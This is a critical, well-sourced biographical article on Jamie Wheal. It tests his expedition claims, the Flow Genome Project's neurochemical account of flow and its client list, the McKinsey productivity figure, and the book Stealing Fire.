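# Jamie Wheal's career: expedition leader, Flow Genome Project founder and author

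## Education, teaching and expedition leadership before 2011

Jamie Wheal is a British-born American writer and trainer whose subject is altered states of mind and their use in sport, business and religion. Before 2011 he taught, led wilderness expeditions and advised companies. In 2011 he and the journalist Steven Kotler founded the Flow Genome Project, a training organization. They published *Stealing Fire* in 2017, and Wheal published *Recapture the Rapture* on his own in 2021. He also speaks about threats to civilization, including artificial intelligence. In *Jamie Wheal Is Austin’s Cassandra of Techno-Optimism*, a profile for *Texas Monthly*, the journalist Rachel Monroe (2021) presented him as a guru of self-optimization who had begun to warn people about the movement that made him known.

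Most of the public record of Wheal's career comes from Wheal himself or from people selling his talks, courses or books. This is a particular problem for the years before 2011, because the most striking claims about them are undated.

Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a demanding activity, with little self-consciousness and an altered sense of time. In Unbeatable Mind's *Jamie Wheal talks about the flow state* (2017), a podcast interview with the former Navy SEAL commander Mark Divine, Wheal described it as a "non-ordinary state of consciousness" that heightens focus, pattern recognition and reaction time, and that people find deeply rewarding, often only afterwards. The Flow Genome Project tells its customers that flow is the state where "you feel your best and you perform your best." This definition requires good performance, which Csikszentmihalyi's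 does not, so it would exclude a musician who is completely absorbed but playing badly. It also makes the claim that flow improves performance partly circular.

The metacrisis is the view that ecological, political and technological dangers, including AI, share underlying causes and that people must understand them together. Nate Hagens, who interviewed Wheal on his podcast The Great Simplification, similarly introduces the show as an attempt to see how energy, the economy, the environment and society fit together.

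### Schooling and teaching

Wheal moved from England to the United States with his family at the age of eight and spent much of his youth in Maryland. In Philosophy for Life's *Jamie Wheal*, an interview with the British writer Jules Evans, he recalled attending a Catholic school and finding its images of the crucifixion macabre. *The meaning of life is absolutely accessible and attainable*, from the speakers' bureau A-Speakers, gives a more dramatic account of his childhood. It traces his whole career to a boy who felt that the world was not "real enough" and that he had no home, and who has sought transcendence ever since. This account may be true, but it also helps the bureau promote him as a speaker on transcendence.

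Wheal graduated from St. Mary's College of Maryland, where he met his future wife, Julie, and then took a master's degree in American studies and environmental history at the University of Colorado Boulder. Divine's podcast later billed him as "a leading expert on the neurophysiology of human performance", and the Flow Genome Project gives his specialty as neuroanthropology, which it describes as the meeting point of culture, biology and psychology. Neither mentions a degree or a research post in neuroscience. Hagens said on The Great Simplification that Wheal had described himself to him as an environmental anthropologist, which is much closer to what he studied.

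Wheal's teaching career is thinly documented. He told Evans that he worked at a boarding school in his early to mid twenties, but named neither the school nor his job there. Hagens said that Wheal "used to teach college", also without naming an institution or subject. Wheal answered Hagens's question without disputing the remark, which weakly supports it.

In the early 2000s he and Julie created a Montessori school. In such schools, which follow the ideas of the Italian physician Maria Montessori, children of different ages share a classroom, choose their own work from materials the teacher has set out, and work for long stretches without interruption. This approach probably appealed to Wheal, who would later teach adults to seek out absorption. Montessori was among the topics of his conversation with Hagens two decades later. Much of this outline of his early life appears in newspaper and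 magazine profiles, although reporters normally rely on the subject for such details.

### Advising companies

The sources don't establish when Wheal began advising companies. The Great Simplification's *Jamie Wheal*, the biography that accompanied the Hagens interview, credits him with "over a decade advising high-growth companies on strategy, execution and leadership." Metacast's *Jamie Wheal* (2022), a podcast directory's listing, dates the episode to 6 April 2022. If the biography was written then, he began in 2012 or a little earlier and did almost none of this work before the Flow Genome Project. But the biography mentions neither of his books, which is odd for 2022, so it was most likely reused from an older text. If that text dates from the project's first years, he began advising around the early 2000s, at about the time of the Montessori school. The biography names no company that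 he advised before 2011.

The named clients come from other biographies, which also give no dates. The Flow Genome Project lists Google, Goldman Sachs, Deloitte, Cisco, YPO (a membership network of company heads), the U.S. Naval War College and Special Operations Command. Many of these engagements may well date from after 2011.

The sources also describe Wheal's work with the two military bodies differently. The organization's own site says he "advised" them. AbeBooks' *Jamie Wheal*, a bookseller's biography, says he has spoken at them and lists them with Stanford and the Harvard Club. Nextory's *Jamie Wheal*, on a subscription service for e-books and audiobooks, says he has advised them and has also "trained Navy Seals". A guest lecture involves much less work than a training contract, so the more modest reading is safer until a date or contract is found.

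### The expedition claims

The fullest account of Wheal's expeditions is a single sentence in *Jamie Wheal*, an undated author biography on the video and essay site Big Think, which lists an ocean rescue, a trip on Everest and a week in the Grand Canyon. The biography mentions *Stealing Fire* but not *Recapture the Rapture*, so it was probably written between 2017 and 2021. Its line about the Naval War College and the corporate clients also appears, nearly word for word, on Nextory and on the Flow Genome Project's site. This suggests a common source, most likely Wheal or a publicist, so the repetition adds little support. Web searches turn up no independent account of any of the three feats.

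According to his Big Think biography, Wheal has "rescued people from the Atlantic Ocean during a hurricane." The biography presents the rescue as part of a career in wilderness guiding but does not give the storm, year, place, number of people or employer. His biography on The Great Simplification includes "surf rescue" in his background, which suggests something closer to lifeguard work, bringing swimmers in through breaking waves. Hurricanes far offshore send heavy surf and strong currents to Atlantic beaches, and lifeguards do rescue people in those conditions. Big Think's wording could describe a rescue from a beach, which would be brave and quite plausible, or one on the open sea in hurricane winds, which would be extraordinary and would probably have left a coast guard report or a newspaper story.

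The Everest claim is more specific, so it is easier to test. According to Big Think's biography, Wheal took "the youngest group of Americans ever to Camp III on the North Face". The biography again gives no year, school, guiding company or fellow leader. The claim does not include reaching the summit. On the usual route from Tibet, Camp III is today the last camp before the summit, above 8,000 metres, where most climbers breathe bottled oxygen. British expeditions of the 1920s gave the same number to a camp at about 6,400 metres, near today's advanced base camp. The biography gives no altitude, which matters because taking young people to 6,400 metres is much less dangerous than taking them to 8,200.

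"Youngest group ever" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the average age, the oldest member or the youngest. The claim needs a date as well, because younger climbers followed. Jordan Romero, a 13-year-old American, reached the summit of Everest from the Tibetan side in 2010. He climbed with adults, so his ascent does not refute a claim about a group, but it shows how much such a record depends on which measure of age is used.

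Expedition records could settle much of this. The Himalayan Database's *Everest* entry for a 2019 attempt by the North Col and Northeast Ridge lists the leader, Charles Scott Woolums, an alpine guide from Oregon, the agency behind the trip, and five members in all, with a column for each person's year of birth. The expedition has an entry even though it failed to reach the summit. A similar entry for Wheal's group would establish the year and route, and the birth years would make it possible to check the word "youngest" directly.

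Nextory describes Wheal more loosely, as "a mountaineer who's guided the North Face of Mount Everest". It omits the young Americans and Camp III, the detail that showed how far the group got, so Wheal sounds like a professional guide who led clients up the face, perhaps to the top. The choice of route matters to mountaineers. The 2019 entry marks the North Col and Northeast Ridge as a standard, commercial route. The Himalayan Database lists a 2024 expedition separately, under the North Face and the Hornbein Couloir, a steep gully high on the wall. On that expedition, professional mountaineers tried to ski the face and gave up above Camp III. People often use "north face" for the whole Tibetan side of the mountain, and Big Think's sentence makes sense if read that way. Nextory's is harder to defend, because readers can't tell from it that the trip may have followed the ordinary route and stopped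 at a camp.

According to Big Think's biography, Wheal took "CEOs into the Grand Canyon for a week of wargames." A war game is an exercise in which teams make decisions against an opponent or in an invented crisis, then review what they did. Businesses use war games to rehearse a price war or a takeover, and a week in a canyon would add fatigue, weather and the lack of a phone signal. The biography names no executives, companies or outfitter. Nothing connects the trip with YPO, though YPO would be an obvious source of chief executives. This is the least surprising of the three feats, since it needs only a guide with some corporate clients, and it is the closest to Wheal's later work.

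| Biography | What it contains on expeditions | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Big Think | Atlantic rescue, young Americans at Camp III, executives' war games | None; probably 2017–2021 |
| Nextory | "guided the North Face of Mount Everest" | None |
| The Great Simplification | "expeditionary leadership, wilderness medicine and surf rescue" | Episode of April 2022; text possibly older |
| Flow Genome Project | Nothing | Course page for early 2023 |

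Wheal seems likely to have a working background in outdoor leadership, because he talks about mountain work like someone who has done it. On Unbeatable Mind he complained about the younger climbers on his most recent ski-guide training with the American Mountain Guides Association, which trains and certifies US guides. He said they all carried GPS units but could not read a topographic map, take a compass bearing or dig a snow cave. This is his own account, and attending a training doesn't show that he was certified. But he mentioned it in passing to illustrate a point about dependence on technology, and people seldom invent that sort of detail. Years later he was still discussing "expedition behavior", the National Outdoor Leadership School's term for how well a person looks after self and group under hardship. The claims about the hurricane and the Everest record need better evidence than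 this.

### Ken Wilber and the Integral Institute

The headmaster of the boarding school gave Wheal a book by Ken Wilber, an American writer who has tried to fit psychology, culture and spirituality into a single model, which he calls integral theory. Wilber holds that anything people do has four sides: what the individual experiences, what others can observe of the individual's body and behavior, what it means to the group, and the social system around it. In meditation, for example, these are the calm the meditator feels, the slower pulse an instrument can measure, the Buddhist teaching that gives the practice its meaning, and the monastery where it takes place. Wilber thinks an account that covers only one side leaves out something real. He also distinguishes states, which come and go within hours, from stages of development, through which a person grows over years.

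Wheal told Evans that he had spent his twenties looking for a wise elder who could explain the mystical experiences he and Julie were having, but had found mostly vague New Age writing. Wilber offered "a rigorous model that includes the subjective". The model also attracted people in business. In *Creating wisdom cultures*, an article on integral coaching and leadership, Jakonen and Kamppinen (2015) observe that the theory has inspired people who want to build better organizations and workplaces as well as those who only want to understand the world.

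Wilber founded the Integral Institute at the end of the 1990s to bring such people together. Wheal estimated that the headmaster's gift came perhaps five to ten years before the institute, which places the boarding-school job roughly in the early 1990s. Kosmos Journal's biography *Bert Parlee* mentions that Parlee, Wilber's chief of staff for five years, led week-long courses at the institute on leadership and on integral practice in daily life.

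Wheal told Evans that he joined the circle feeling "like Lancelot willing to lay down his sword for King Arthur." Within months he had changed his mind. He accused Wilber of running "a completely dysfunctional fiefdom", and he thought many of the followers were intellectuals who were arrogantly certain of Wilber's conclusions and lacked emotional intelligence. Julie stopped inviting them to dinner. People who master a theory that ranks people by stage of development can easily conclude that they have reached the top stage. Still, the Philosophy for Life interview gives only Wheal's side. He gave no date and described no particular incident, and he was speaking about two decades later, after writing a book that warns against gurus. He also told Evans emphatically that he had never tried to join a religion or a movement, which is hard to reconcile with his description of joining Wilber's circle.

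He called the disappointment a blessing, because it kept him from tying his career to Wilber's. He still drew on Wilber's ideas after his allegiance ended. In 2017 he told Divine on Unbeatable Mind that they shared a background in integral theory and the study of adult development, and he explained his interest in flow partly in those terms. Peak experiences pass within hours, but Wheal hoped that people who learned to reach them more often would also develop lasting traits, and so mature as well as feel good.

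## The Flow Genome Project and peak-performance training

Wheal and Steven Kotler had spoken only once, by phone, before the Los Angeles meeting that led to the Flow Genome Project, Kotler said in Mixergy's *How to achieve a massive upgrade in productivity*, a podcast interview from about 2015. Kotler had been ill with Lyme disease for years when a friend talked him into going surfing, and he felt so much better while surfing that he looked for a scientific explanation. The neuroscientists he consulted said flow sounded too New Age for them to raise money for it, but they offered to support him if he started something himself. He rented a conference room and emailed everyone he knew. He expected about five people, and 25 came. Kotler had never run a meeting, so he asked Wheal to help, and Wheal impressed him so much that he decided he had found his partner. They founded the organization in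 2011.

According to Kotler, Wheal had learned this skill over a decade of coaching executives with Stagen, a leadership-training firm. This makes it more likely that Wheal's corporate work began in the early 2000s. In *Flow Genome Project’s Jamie Wheal Rethinks Human Potential*, an interview in 24 Hour Fitness's magazine, 24Life, Wheal said that Kotler's passion was the neuroscience, while Wheal himself brought developmental psychology and experience of mountain guiding. Wheal came up with the name. Kotler told Mixergy that "genome" was a metaphor, which they liked because it suggested hard science and sounded great. Wheal owned 60 percent of the company and Kotler 40.

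The project's stated goal was to map the "genome" of flow by 2020 and share the results freely. Kotler said he and Wheal had not planned to train the general public, but started after readers of his book *The Rise of Superman* (2014), about flow among extreme athletes, kept asking for a course. Wheal turned their material into an online program, Flow Fundamentals, which drew 50 people the first time and 100 the second. By the time of the Mixergy interview, speeches and training brought in about half a million dollars a year, too little to fund much brain research.

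Kotler also said that people who finished the course reported fivefold increases in flow and in creativity. These figures came from surveys of paying customers, and he mentioned no comparison group. The organization's free online quiz, which tells people their "flow profile", has a similar weakness. The people who take it sought it out, so they are not a random sample, regardless of their number. Kotler called the quiz one of the largest studies in its field when 9,000 people had taken it, and HuffPost later put the number above 50,000.

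Outside audiences disagreed about the project from early on. Ewing (2013), in *#reThink13 : Hey Ho Let’s Flow*, described a keynote Kotler gave for the project at a market-research conference. One veteran researcher tweeted that it was the worst he had seen in 20 years, while Ewing thought it was entertaining even for people who considered it rubbish.

The most ambitious product was the Flow Dojo, a training and research center with equipment meant to induce flow. It was mainly Wheal's idea, and the founders tried to raise money for it on AngelList, a site where start-ups find investors. In the fall of 2015 they took a prototype to Google's headquarters, where a selected group of employees trained for six weeks and then used the equipment for two. One machine was a swing that could loop all the way around. According to HuffPost, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin completed a loop on his first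 try while wearing EEG sensors, which record the brain's electrical activity. HuffPost gives no results from the sensors, but the swing probably holds a rider's attention because it combines risk, hard physical effort and instant feedback. The Dojo is not among the trainings the organization now advertises.

### Five days at Esalen

Jessica Marie Carson's *Bracing For Impact* gives the fullest description of an early program, a five-day workshop called "Prometheus Rising". Carson, a writer and entrepreneur with a background in neuroscience, attended it around 2015 at the Esalen Institute, a retreat center on the California coast. An email beforehand warned participants that the week might be profane and uncomfortable. Wheal and Kotler opened the workshop with a fast-moving lecture on flow to a group that included doctors, athletes and technology executives.

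Carson told Travis Brewer, a finalist on the television show *American Ninja Warrior*, that fear of falling was holding back her yoga. He took her onto the lawn and taught her to fall, and within minutes she was doing poses she had not known she could do. In a class afterwards, the instructors taught that flow comes in a cycle of struggle, release, flow and recovery. They said the lesson had supplied the right conditions for it: a challenge near the limit of her skill, a clear goal, new surroundings, physical involvement and the risk of landing on her head. The explanation sounds reasonable, but the list is so broad that almost any absorbing experience would fit it afterwards.

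Wheal and Kotler lectured at ten each night on "hedonic engineering", their term for using sex, drugs, music and breathing exercises to change one's state of mind. One session of deep, rapid breathing gave Carson what she called a profoundly hallucinogenic experience. Such breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling, dizziness and altered perception within minutes, whether or not a person is in flow. She left describing a "120-hour-long high", but she wrote at the end of the week, too early to know whether any effects would last.

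Carson gives no price for her week, but about $5,000 is a fair guess. Two years later, the *New York Times* ran an article by Casey Schwartz on the organization under the headline "How to Hack Your Brain (for $5,000)", and Flow Genome Project's membership page, *Find the Others*, still gives the cost of its full courses as "$5K+". Carson's account also appeared on 24 Hour Fitness's site. Lashaun Dale, the editor-in-chief who interviewed Wheal for 24Life, was later listed as an adviser in Flow Genome Project's *Our People*, so this coverage may not have been fully independent.

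### The neurochemical theory

Kotler and Wheal taught roughly this argument:

1. Flow requires complete attention to the present task. Certain "triggers" capture attention, such as risk, clear goals, immediate feedback and a task slightly beyond one's skill.
2. As attention narrows, the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning and self-reflection, "turns off". The sense of self and the sense of time fade with it.
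3. The brain releases six chemicals: dopamine, serotonin, oxytocin, norepinephrine, anandamide and endorphins. They sharpen focus, relieve pain, give pleasure and help people learn.
4. Someone who understands this mechanism can work backwards from it and produce flow more often.

Wheal went furthest on the last point, telling 24Life that people could follow "paint-by-numbers instructions" to reach such states and "pretty much program consciousness". The chemistry was less settled than this suggests, even within the organization, since Carson's list of five chemicals did not include oxytocin.

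The practical advice is familiar and does not depend on the list of six chemicals, which mainly makes it sound more scientific. Csikszentmihalyi connected flow with a balance of challenge and skill by asking people about their experiences, without measuring neurotransmitters. A piano teacher who picks a slightly harder piece for a pupil is following the same advice, and it would be just as good if the list were wrong.

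Of the six, norepinephrine, which helps regulate alertness, has been theorized about in the most detail. Van der Linden, Tops and Bakker (2021), in *The Neuroscience of the Flow State*, argue that the brain's norepinephrine system helps determine whether a person stays with a task or gives up. *Go with the flow* (2020) presents a model that also includes dopamine and concludes that both systems "likely play a role". A 2023 experiment, *Changes in pupil dilation and P300 amplitude*, supports the "possible involvement" of norepinephrine, but it relied on indirect measures, pupil size and a brain wave.

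Research on running offers some support for a role for anandamide and endorphins. Siebers, Canales-Romero and Fuss (2026), in *The Neurochemical Orchestra of the Runner’s High*, report that endocannabinoids, which include anandamide, reliably rise in the blood during moderate endurance exercise. That doesn't show whether the same happens in a programmer absorbed in code. *Physical exercise induces mental flow related to catecholamine levels*, a 2023 study of men, linked flow to catecholamines, which include dopamine and norepinephrine, in noncompetitive exercise but not in competition. This difference makes it less likely that one combination of chemicals accounts for all flow.

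Kotler's claim that the prefrontal cortex becomes quieter in flow is partly right. He credited it to the psychologist Arne Dietrich, who proposed the idea, and to Charles Limb, who scanned the brains of improvising musicians. A systematic review from January 2026, *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, found that the middle part of the prefrontal cortex becomes quieter in flow, which fits the loss of self-consciousness, but that the outer parts, which help control attention, become more active. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies*, a review published two months later, also describes more activity in an outer prefrontal area when a task is neither too easy nor too hard.

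Even these findings are tentative. The studies in the January review were laboratory experiments or observations of moderate quality. *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states*, a 2024 review, concludes that a clear mechanism "remains elusive" and that the field has a replication problem. In September 2026, *Practical flow state detection*, a paper on recognizing flow with portable EEG headbands, still described the physiological evidence as limited and inconsistent.

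Better evidence supports the claim that people can make flow more likely. The same paper cites an experiment in which participants reported the most flow when the difficulty was right for them. The claim that people can produce flow at will goes much further. Gold and Ciorciari (2020), in *A Review on the Role of the Neuroscience of Flow States*, call flow "elusive" and "not easily attained". Kotler told Mixergy that even people who are very good at producing flow can lose access to it for long stretches, and that at least twice during every book he ends up face-down on the floor, pounding it.

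### The McKinsey figure

Kotler began his case to Mixergy's audience of entrepreneurs with a ten-year study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which he said had found top executives five times more productive in flow. By that figure, a person could spend Monday in flow, take the rest of the week off and keep up with everyone else. He then said that someone who works two days a week in flow is "1,000 percent more productive than the competition", but that doesn't follow from the McKinsey figure.

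If an ordinary day's work counts as 1 unit and a day in flow as 5, someone who spends two days of a five-day week in flow produces 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13 units, against 5 for a colleague who is never in flow. That is 2.6 times as much, or 160 percent more. To be 1,000 percent more productive, the person would have to produce 55 units, so each day in flow would have to be worth 26 ordinary days. Kotler probably got the 1,000 percent figure by doubling 500 percent.

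The figure of five is also an estimate by executives, not a measurement. It comes from *Increasing the ‘meaning quotient’ of work*, a 2013 McKinsey Quarterly article that the Drucker Institute's *The Meaning Quotient* attributes to Susie Cranston and Scott Keller. Over ten years of workshops, McKinsey's consultants had asked more than 5,000 executives to recall a time when they performed at their peak with a team and to identify what had made it possible. They also asked how much more productive the executives had been at their peak than on average. Answers varied, but the most common one at senior levels was five times. The article does not say whether anyone checked these answers against actual output. People asked to recall their best work are likely to choose a memorable success and overestimate their productivity.

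The executives were comparing their peak output with their average, which already includes their peaks. Most said that they and their employees were at their peak less than 10 percent of the time. If the true share is 10 percent, their output the rest of the time must be about 0.56 of the average. Someone who spends two days in five at peak would then produce 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.56, or about 2.3 times the average. This would still be a very large gain, if the executives' guesses were right.

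McKinsey (2021) later repeated that senior executives "reported" being five times more productive. *Flow at Work*, a paper by Kotler's next organization, Flow Research Collective, and the consulting firm Deloitte, was also more careful than Kotler had been. It attributes the figure to senior executives "claiming" an improvement. The paper's own survey of 115 employees at 26 companies found that people who experienced more flow at work also tended to be happier there.

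### Deric Bownds's criticism and Wheal's reply

Schwartz's article annoyed Deric Bownds, a retired University of Wisconsin biologist who writes about the mind. In MindBlog's *Modern flimflam men?* (2017), he complained that the organization's website had a lot of talk about neurotransmitters but no list of its neuroscientists and no references for its claims. He then bought *Stealing Fire*, the founders' book on altered states, and followed its notes, some of which led to a jumble of review articles and others to broken web pages. He respected Csikszentmihalyi's original work, but suspected that the organization's results were a "mass placebo effect" produced by charismatic performers.

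Bownds was right about the references. His placebo idea was, as he said himself, only a suspicion, and he was judging from a website, a video and a book. Mike Walterman, who had taken two of the courses, gave him some support. Walterman had learned a lot from his classmates in Flow Fundamentals, but he said the instructor of the second course answered requests for evidence with credentials and famous names. He also said the organization sold each course by promising to reveal the secrets of *Stealing Fire*, then made the same promise about private coaching. A staff member replied with corrected links and said the coaching offered individual attention, not hidden information. MindBlog (2018) highlighted this exchange the following year.

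A two-part reply then appeared under Wheal's name. He objected to being called a quick-buck marketer and said that he and his colleagues had worked mostly for free or low pay for twenty years. He pointed to more than 15,000 words of endnotes in *Stealing Fire*. He wrote that if he and his colleagues did not know what they were talking about, the critics must be "smarter than the best minds at Stanford", where he had spoken twice and was working with two laboratories. He also mentioned talks at MIT, a research project on trauma and breathing at Johns Hopkins, and work with American and British special operations forces.

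This was a poor answer to Bownds, who had complained about the content of the notes rather than their length. A university can invite someone to a conference without endorsing a theory about six neurotransmitters, and Wheal cited no studies to support it. He also did what Walterman had accused the instructor of doing. The organization has since met one of Bownds's objections by publishing a list of 13 advisers. They include a photographer, a kiteboarder and a Harvard psychiatrist, and the list identifies one, David Eagleman, as a neuroscientist.

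### The claimed clients

The organization's client list has changed over the years. In 24Life it included the owners of teams in the NFL, the NBA, Major League Baseball and the English Premier League. The host of Unbeatable Mind described these clients as "major league sports teams", which sounds like work with the players. More recent lists omit the owners, and *Find the Others* adds Nike, Facebook, Disney and Sandhurst, the British army's officer academy.

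| Claimed client | Evidence beyond the list itself |
|---|---|
| Google | The 2015 prototype and Brin's ride on the swing, both as Wheal and Kotler told them |
| Deloitte | Wheal spoke of a joint study; the paper that appeared came from Kotler's later organization |
| Goldman Sachs | Praise from an unnamed senior partner on a course page |
| Special Operations Command | Wheal's reply to Bownds; a retired Navy SEAL later taught with him |
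| Naval War College, Red Bull, Nike, Sandhurst | None found |
| Owners of sports teams | None found |

Kotler told Mixergy that he could not name most corporate clients and that the projects then under way were pilots with about 100 people per company. Companies often want confidentiality, so missing evidence doesn't show that a claim is false. But the list does not distinguish single lectures from longer work such as the eight-week project at Google.

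### The split from Kotler and the years since

Bownds broke the news of the founders' separation on 16 August 2019 in the MindBlog post *A Schism in Flow-land?*. An employee of Kotler's new company, the Flow Research Collective, had emailed Bownds asking him to change a link because readers were still reaching "the old company that Steven resigned from". The email gave no reason for the resignation and represents only Kotler's side. Wheal kept the Flow Genome Project, and he and Kotler now had competing websites selling flow training.

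Wheal described his new direction in a January 2021 newsletter, *Are your head, heart, spine and feet on straight?* He rejected "biohacking" and promised no supplements, advertisers or affiliate marketing. The organization would charge "a premium tuition" or give its material away. It would train leaders by combining outdoor guiding with Montessori-style learning and the experience of Curt Cronin, a retired Navy SEAL commander. Wheal did not mention mapping the genome of flow, although the 2020 deadline for it had just passed.

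Cronin became Wheal's most prominent colleague after Kotler. The Flow Genome Project's *Become an Embodied Peak Performance Expert*, which advertised a year-long guide certification for 2023, calls him "our executive director". Trainees had monthly calls with Cronin and Wheal, led a group of students through an online course, spent a week in a Utah canyon, took wilderness medical training and did community service. The two also taught the project's online leadership course, Leading Through Fire, in which Cronin gave the session on resilience. By October 2024 Wheal was executive director, and Cronin was no longer on the team page.

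The organization has kept running events. *Camp Omega Flow Genome Project*, a listing in the local newspaper The Sopris Sun, confirms the summer retreat of July 2023. Flow Genome Project's *Camp Omega 2024 (Interview Deposit)* lists a refundable $250 deposit for applicants to be interviewed for the 2024 retreat near Telluride. The organization now also runs an online community, Homegrown Humans, which costs $97 a month or $930 a year and includes monthly calls, a film and book club and a library of short courses. Annual members get $500 of their fee back as credit towards a longer training, so the community also helps sell the expensive courses.

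The training Wheal sells has moved closer to his earlier work as a guide. Flow Genome Project's *Flow Canyons* advertised a six-week leadership course for 15 people in 2025, with an expedition in Utah from 19 to 25 October. Students would learn to make fire and shelter, then practice different ways of organizing a group, from tribal to military to consensus. The page mentions disruption from AI as one reason leaders need such training. It also invites people to stop "chasing peak states" and work on lasting stages of development, an idea Wheal had taken from integral theory long before. It claims Harvard research found such growth takes three to five years and that the course cuts this to between 12 and 18 months, but cites no study for either figure.

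The organization advertised a backpacking version of Camp Omega, to be held near Crested Butte, Colorado, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, for 15 to 30 people instead of the usual 50 to 75. Flow Genome Project's *Camp Omega* describes a program that combines navigation and wilderness medicine with breathing exercises, singing, poetry and philosophy. Its biography of Wheal clears up part of his Everest claim by putting his young group's highest point at 23,000 feet (about 7,000 metres), well below today's Camp III.

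## Stealing Fire and Recapture the Rapture

Wheal and Kotler were still running the Flow Genome Project together when HarperCollins published *Stealing Fire* in February 2017. The book widens their subject from flow to what Wheal calls non-ordinary states, which also include meditation, trance and psychedelic experiences. They call these states *ecstasis*, which, according to Kirkus Reviews, they define as "stepping beyond oneself". Wheal wrote *Recapture the Rapture* (2021) without Kotler, and in it he is much warier of the people who seek such states.

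### The argument of Stealing Fire

On The Great Simplification, Wheal summed up *Stealing Fire* as a contest between "Prometheans" and "priests". In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. Wheal's Prometheans bring ideas back from altered states and use them to change their culture, and his priests are the authorities who try to stop them. He traces the contest from the Eleusinian Mysteries, secret initiation rites in ancient Greece, through the 1960s to the Burning Man festival and current psychedelic research. *Stealing Fire* proposes to "open source" the techniques, as programmers do with free software. Wheal argued that if everyone knows how to reach these states, no institution can shut them down.

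Stealing Fire gives all these states four features, which MindBlog lists as selflessness, timelessness, effortlessness and richness. The first two are part of Csikszentmihalyi's definition of flow, and effortlessness means that a person can keep doing the activity without willpower. Richness, the sense of taking in unusually vivid and important information, matters most to the argument, because a Promethean has to bring back something useful. But people can feel they have had an insight when they haven't. The American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes once wrote down what he believed was the secret of the universe while breathing ether, and later found that he had written "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout."

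The four features also leave out fear. In *The ecstatic experience economy* (The History of Emotions Blog, 2017), Jules Evans objected to the authors' phrase "north-of-happy" because ecstatic experiences are often terrifying. Evans, who later interviewed Wheal for Philosophy for Life, was responding to a podcast and had not yet read *Stealing Fire*. His own book on ecstasy was due out two months later. He agreed with much of what he heard. The authors count technology, along with psychology, neurobiology and pharmacology, as one of four forces behind a current revolution, but Evans was less convinced that it has made ecstasy more available than ever. He pointed out that 120 million people attended the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival, in 2013 with little more than tents, cannabis and a river.

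### Alcibiades and other rebels

*Stealing Fire* opens with the Athenian general Alcibiades. In Library Journal's summary of the book, he gave party guests a drink that first terrified them and then altered their consciousness. The story concerns the Eleusinian Mysteries, rites in which initiates drank a barley mixture called kykeon. In 415 BC Athenians accused Alcibiades of staging the rites in a private house and sentenced him to death after he fled. His story seems to suit the book well, since a rebel takes a powerful experience out of the temple and the authorities try to kill him.

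The history fits less well. In Plutarch's account, Alcibiades was charged with dressing as the high priest and acting out the secret ceremony for his friends, with no mention of a drink. The idea that kykeon contained a drug is a modern theory with little evidence. Alcibiades's rivals also had political reasons to pursue him, since he was about to command an invasion of Sicily. The biggest problem for the thesis is that Athens itself ran the Mysteries, promoted them for centuries, and initiated women and slaves as well as citizens. It punished people who copied or revealed the ceremony. This supports the narrower claim that authorities want to control who provides altered states.

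Kotler and Wheal made a better case for the narrower claim in an essay they wrote for the book but left out. In the late 19th century, Native Americans spread a new ceremony using peyote, a cactus that contains the psychedelic mescaline. Some of the most violent opposition came from the shamans of the Mescalero Apache, who had controlled access to the spirit world until peyote let ordinary people reach it without a shaman's training.

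The essay's modern example is David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs. In 2009 he published an article comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and the home secretary reprimanded him. According to the essay, Nutt then published a ranking of 20 drugs in *The Lancet*, with alcohol as the most harmful and magic mushrooms as the least, and lost his post. In fact, the government dismissed him in October 2009, after a lecture in which he made similar arguments. *The Lancet* published the ranking a year later, and he produced it with a new committee he had set up after his dismissal. The error is easy to find, but the example still supports the essay's point because the government did punish Nutt for unwelcome advice.

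The essay's arithmetic is careless too. It reports 10,000 harmful events for every 60 million ecstasy tablets, which is one in 6,000, but gives the rate as one in 10,000. It puts the risk of riding at one in 350, which makes riding about 17 times as dangerous, yet it describes the two risks as "several orders of magnitude apart". It also attributes alcoholism among Native Americans to the lack of an enzyme needed to break down alcohol, a claim that research since the 1970s has not supported. Kotler and Wheal may have dropped the essay for reasons of space, and its errors do not prove that the published book contains similar ones, but they do show how the two men handled evidence when they had a good story.

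### The altered states economy

The best-known number in *Stealing Fire* is its estimate that people spend about $4 trillion a year on altering their state of mind. Kirkus Reviews puts the figure at $3 trillion to $4 trillion. The book adds up the sales of industries that it counts as altering consciousness. The History of Emotions Blog lists these as legal and illegal drugs, alcohol, extreme sports, video games, gambling, festivals, IMAX cinemas, self-help and psychology. In Big Think's video interview *How We Chase Dopamine*, Kotler also included pornography and social media. Neither the blog nor the interview breaks the total down by industry.

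World economic output was about $76 trillion in 2016, so the estimate equals roughly a twentieth of it. The total depends almost entirely on what the authors include. A bottle of wine counts in full whether the buyer wants to get drunk or drink it with roast chicken. So does a visit to a psychologist, although many patients go to feel normal. Some of the included figures are also very uncertain. The research group Global Financial Integrity put the illegal drug trade in 2014 at between $426 billion and $652 billion.

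Kotler justified including social media by saying that its chemical rewards resemble those of altered states. He said that an unexpected text message produces a "400 percent spike in dopamine", about as much as cocaine. Wheal described the effect on The Great Simplification as a "400x boost", which is about 80 times larger. The research behind both figures involved animals waiting for uncertain rewards, not people checking their phones. Someone scrolling through a feed to see who liked a photograph is hardly experiencing selflessness, so Stealing Fire defines ecstasis more loosely when it adds up the money spent on it than when it describes the state.

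The large total also fits poorly with the claim that authorities suppress altered states. Kotler and Wheal call this an "underground economy", but breweries, casinos and cinemas advertise, pay taxes and in many countries hold licenses. Evans thought the figure was rough but agreed with Kotler and Wheal's main point that people badly want to lose themselves and businesses make money from it.

### Authorship, reviews and sales

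Wheal told Philosophy for Life that *Stealing Fire* was "85% my life and my experiences". He said he had spent a year helping with Kotler's previous book and had refused to "do the Cyrano de Bergerac thing again", a reference to the French play whose hero writes love letters for another man to sign. The idea for *Stealing Fire* came partly from a private dinner at the United Nations, where people discussing legalizing cannabis said goodbye with "see you on the Playa", meaning the desert site of Burning Man. He then met the same kind of people on Necker Island, Richard Branson's private Caribbean island.

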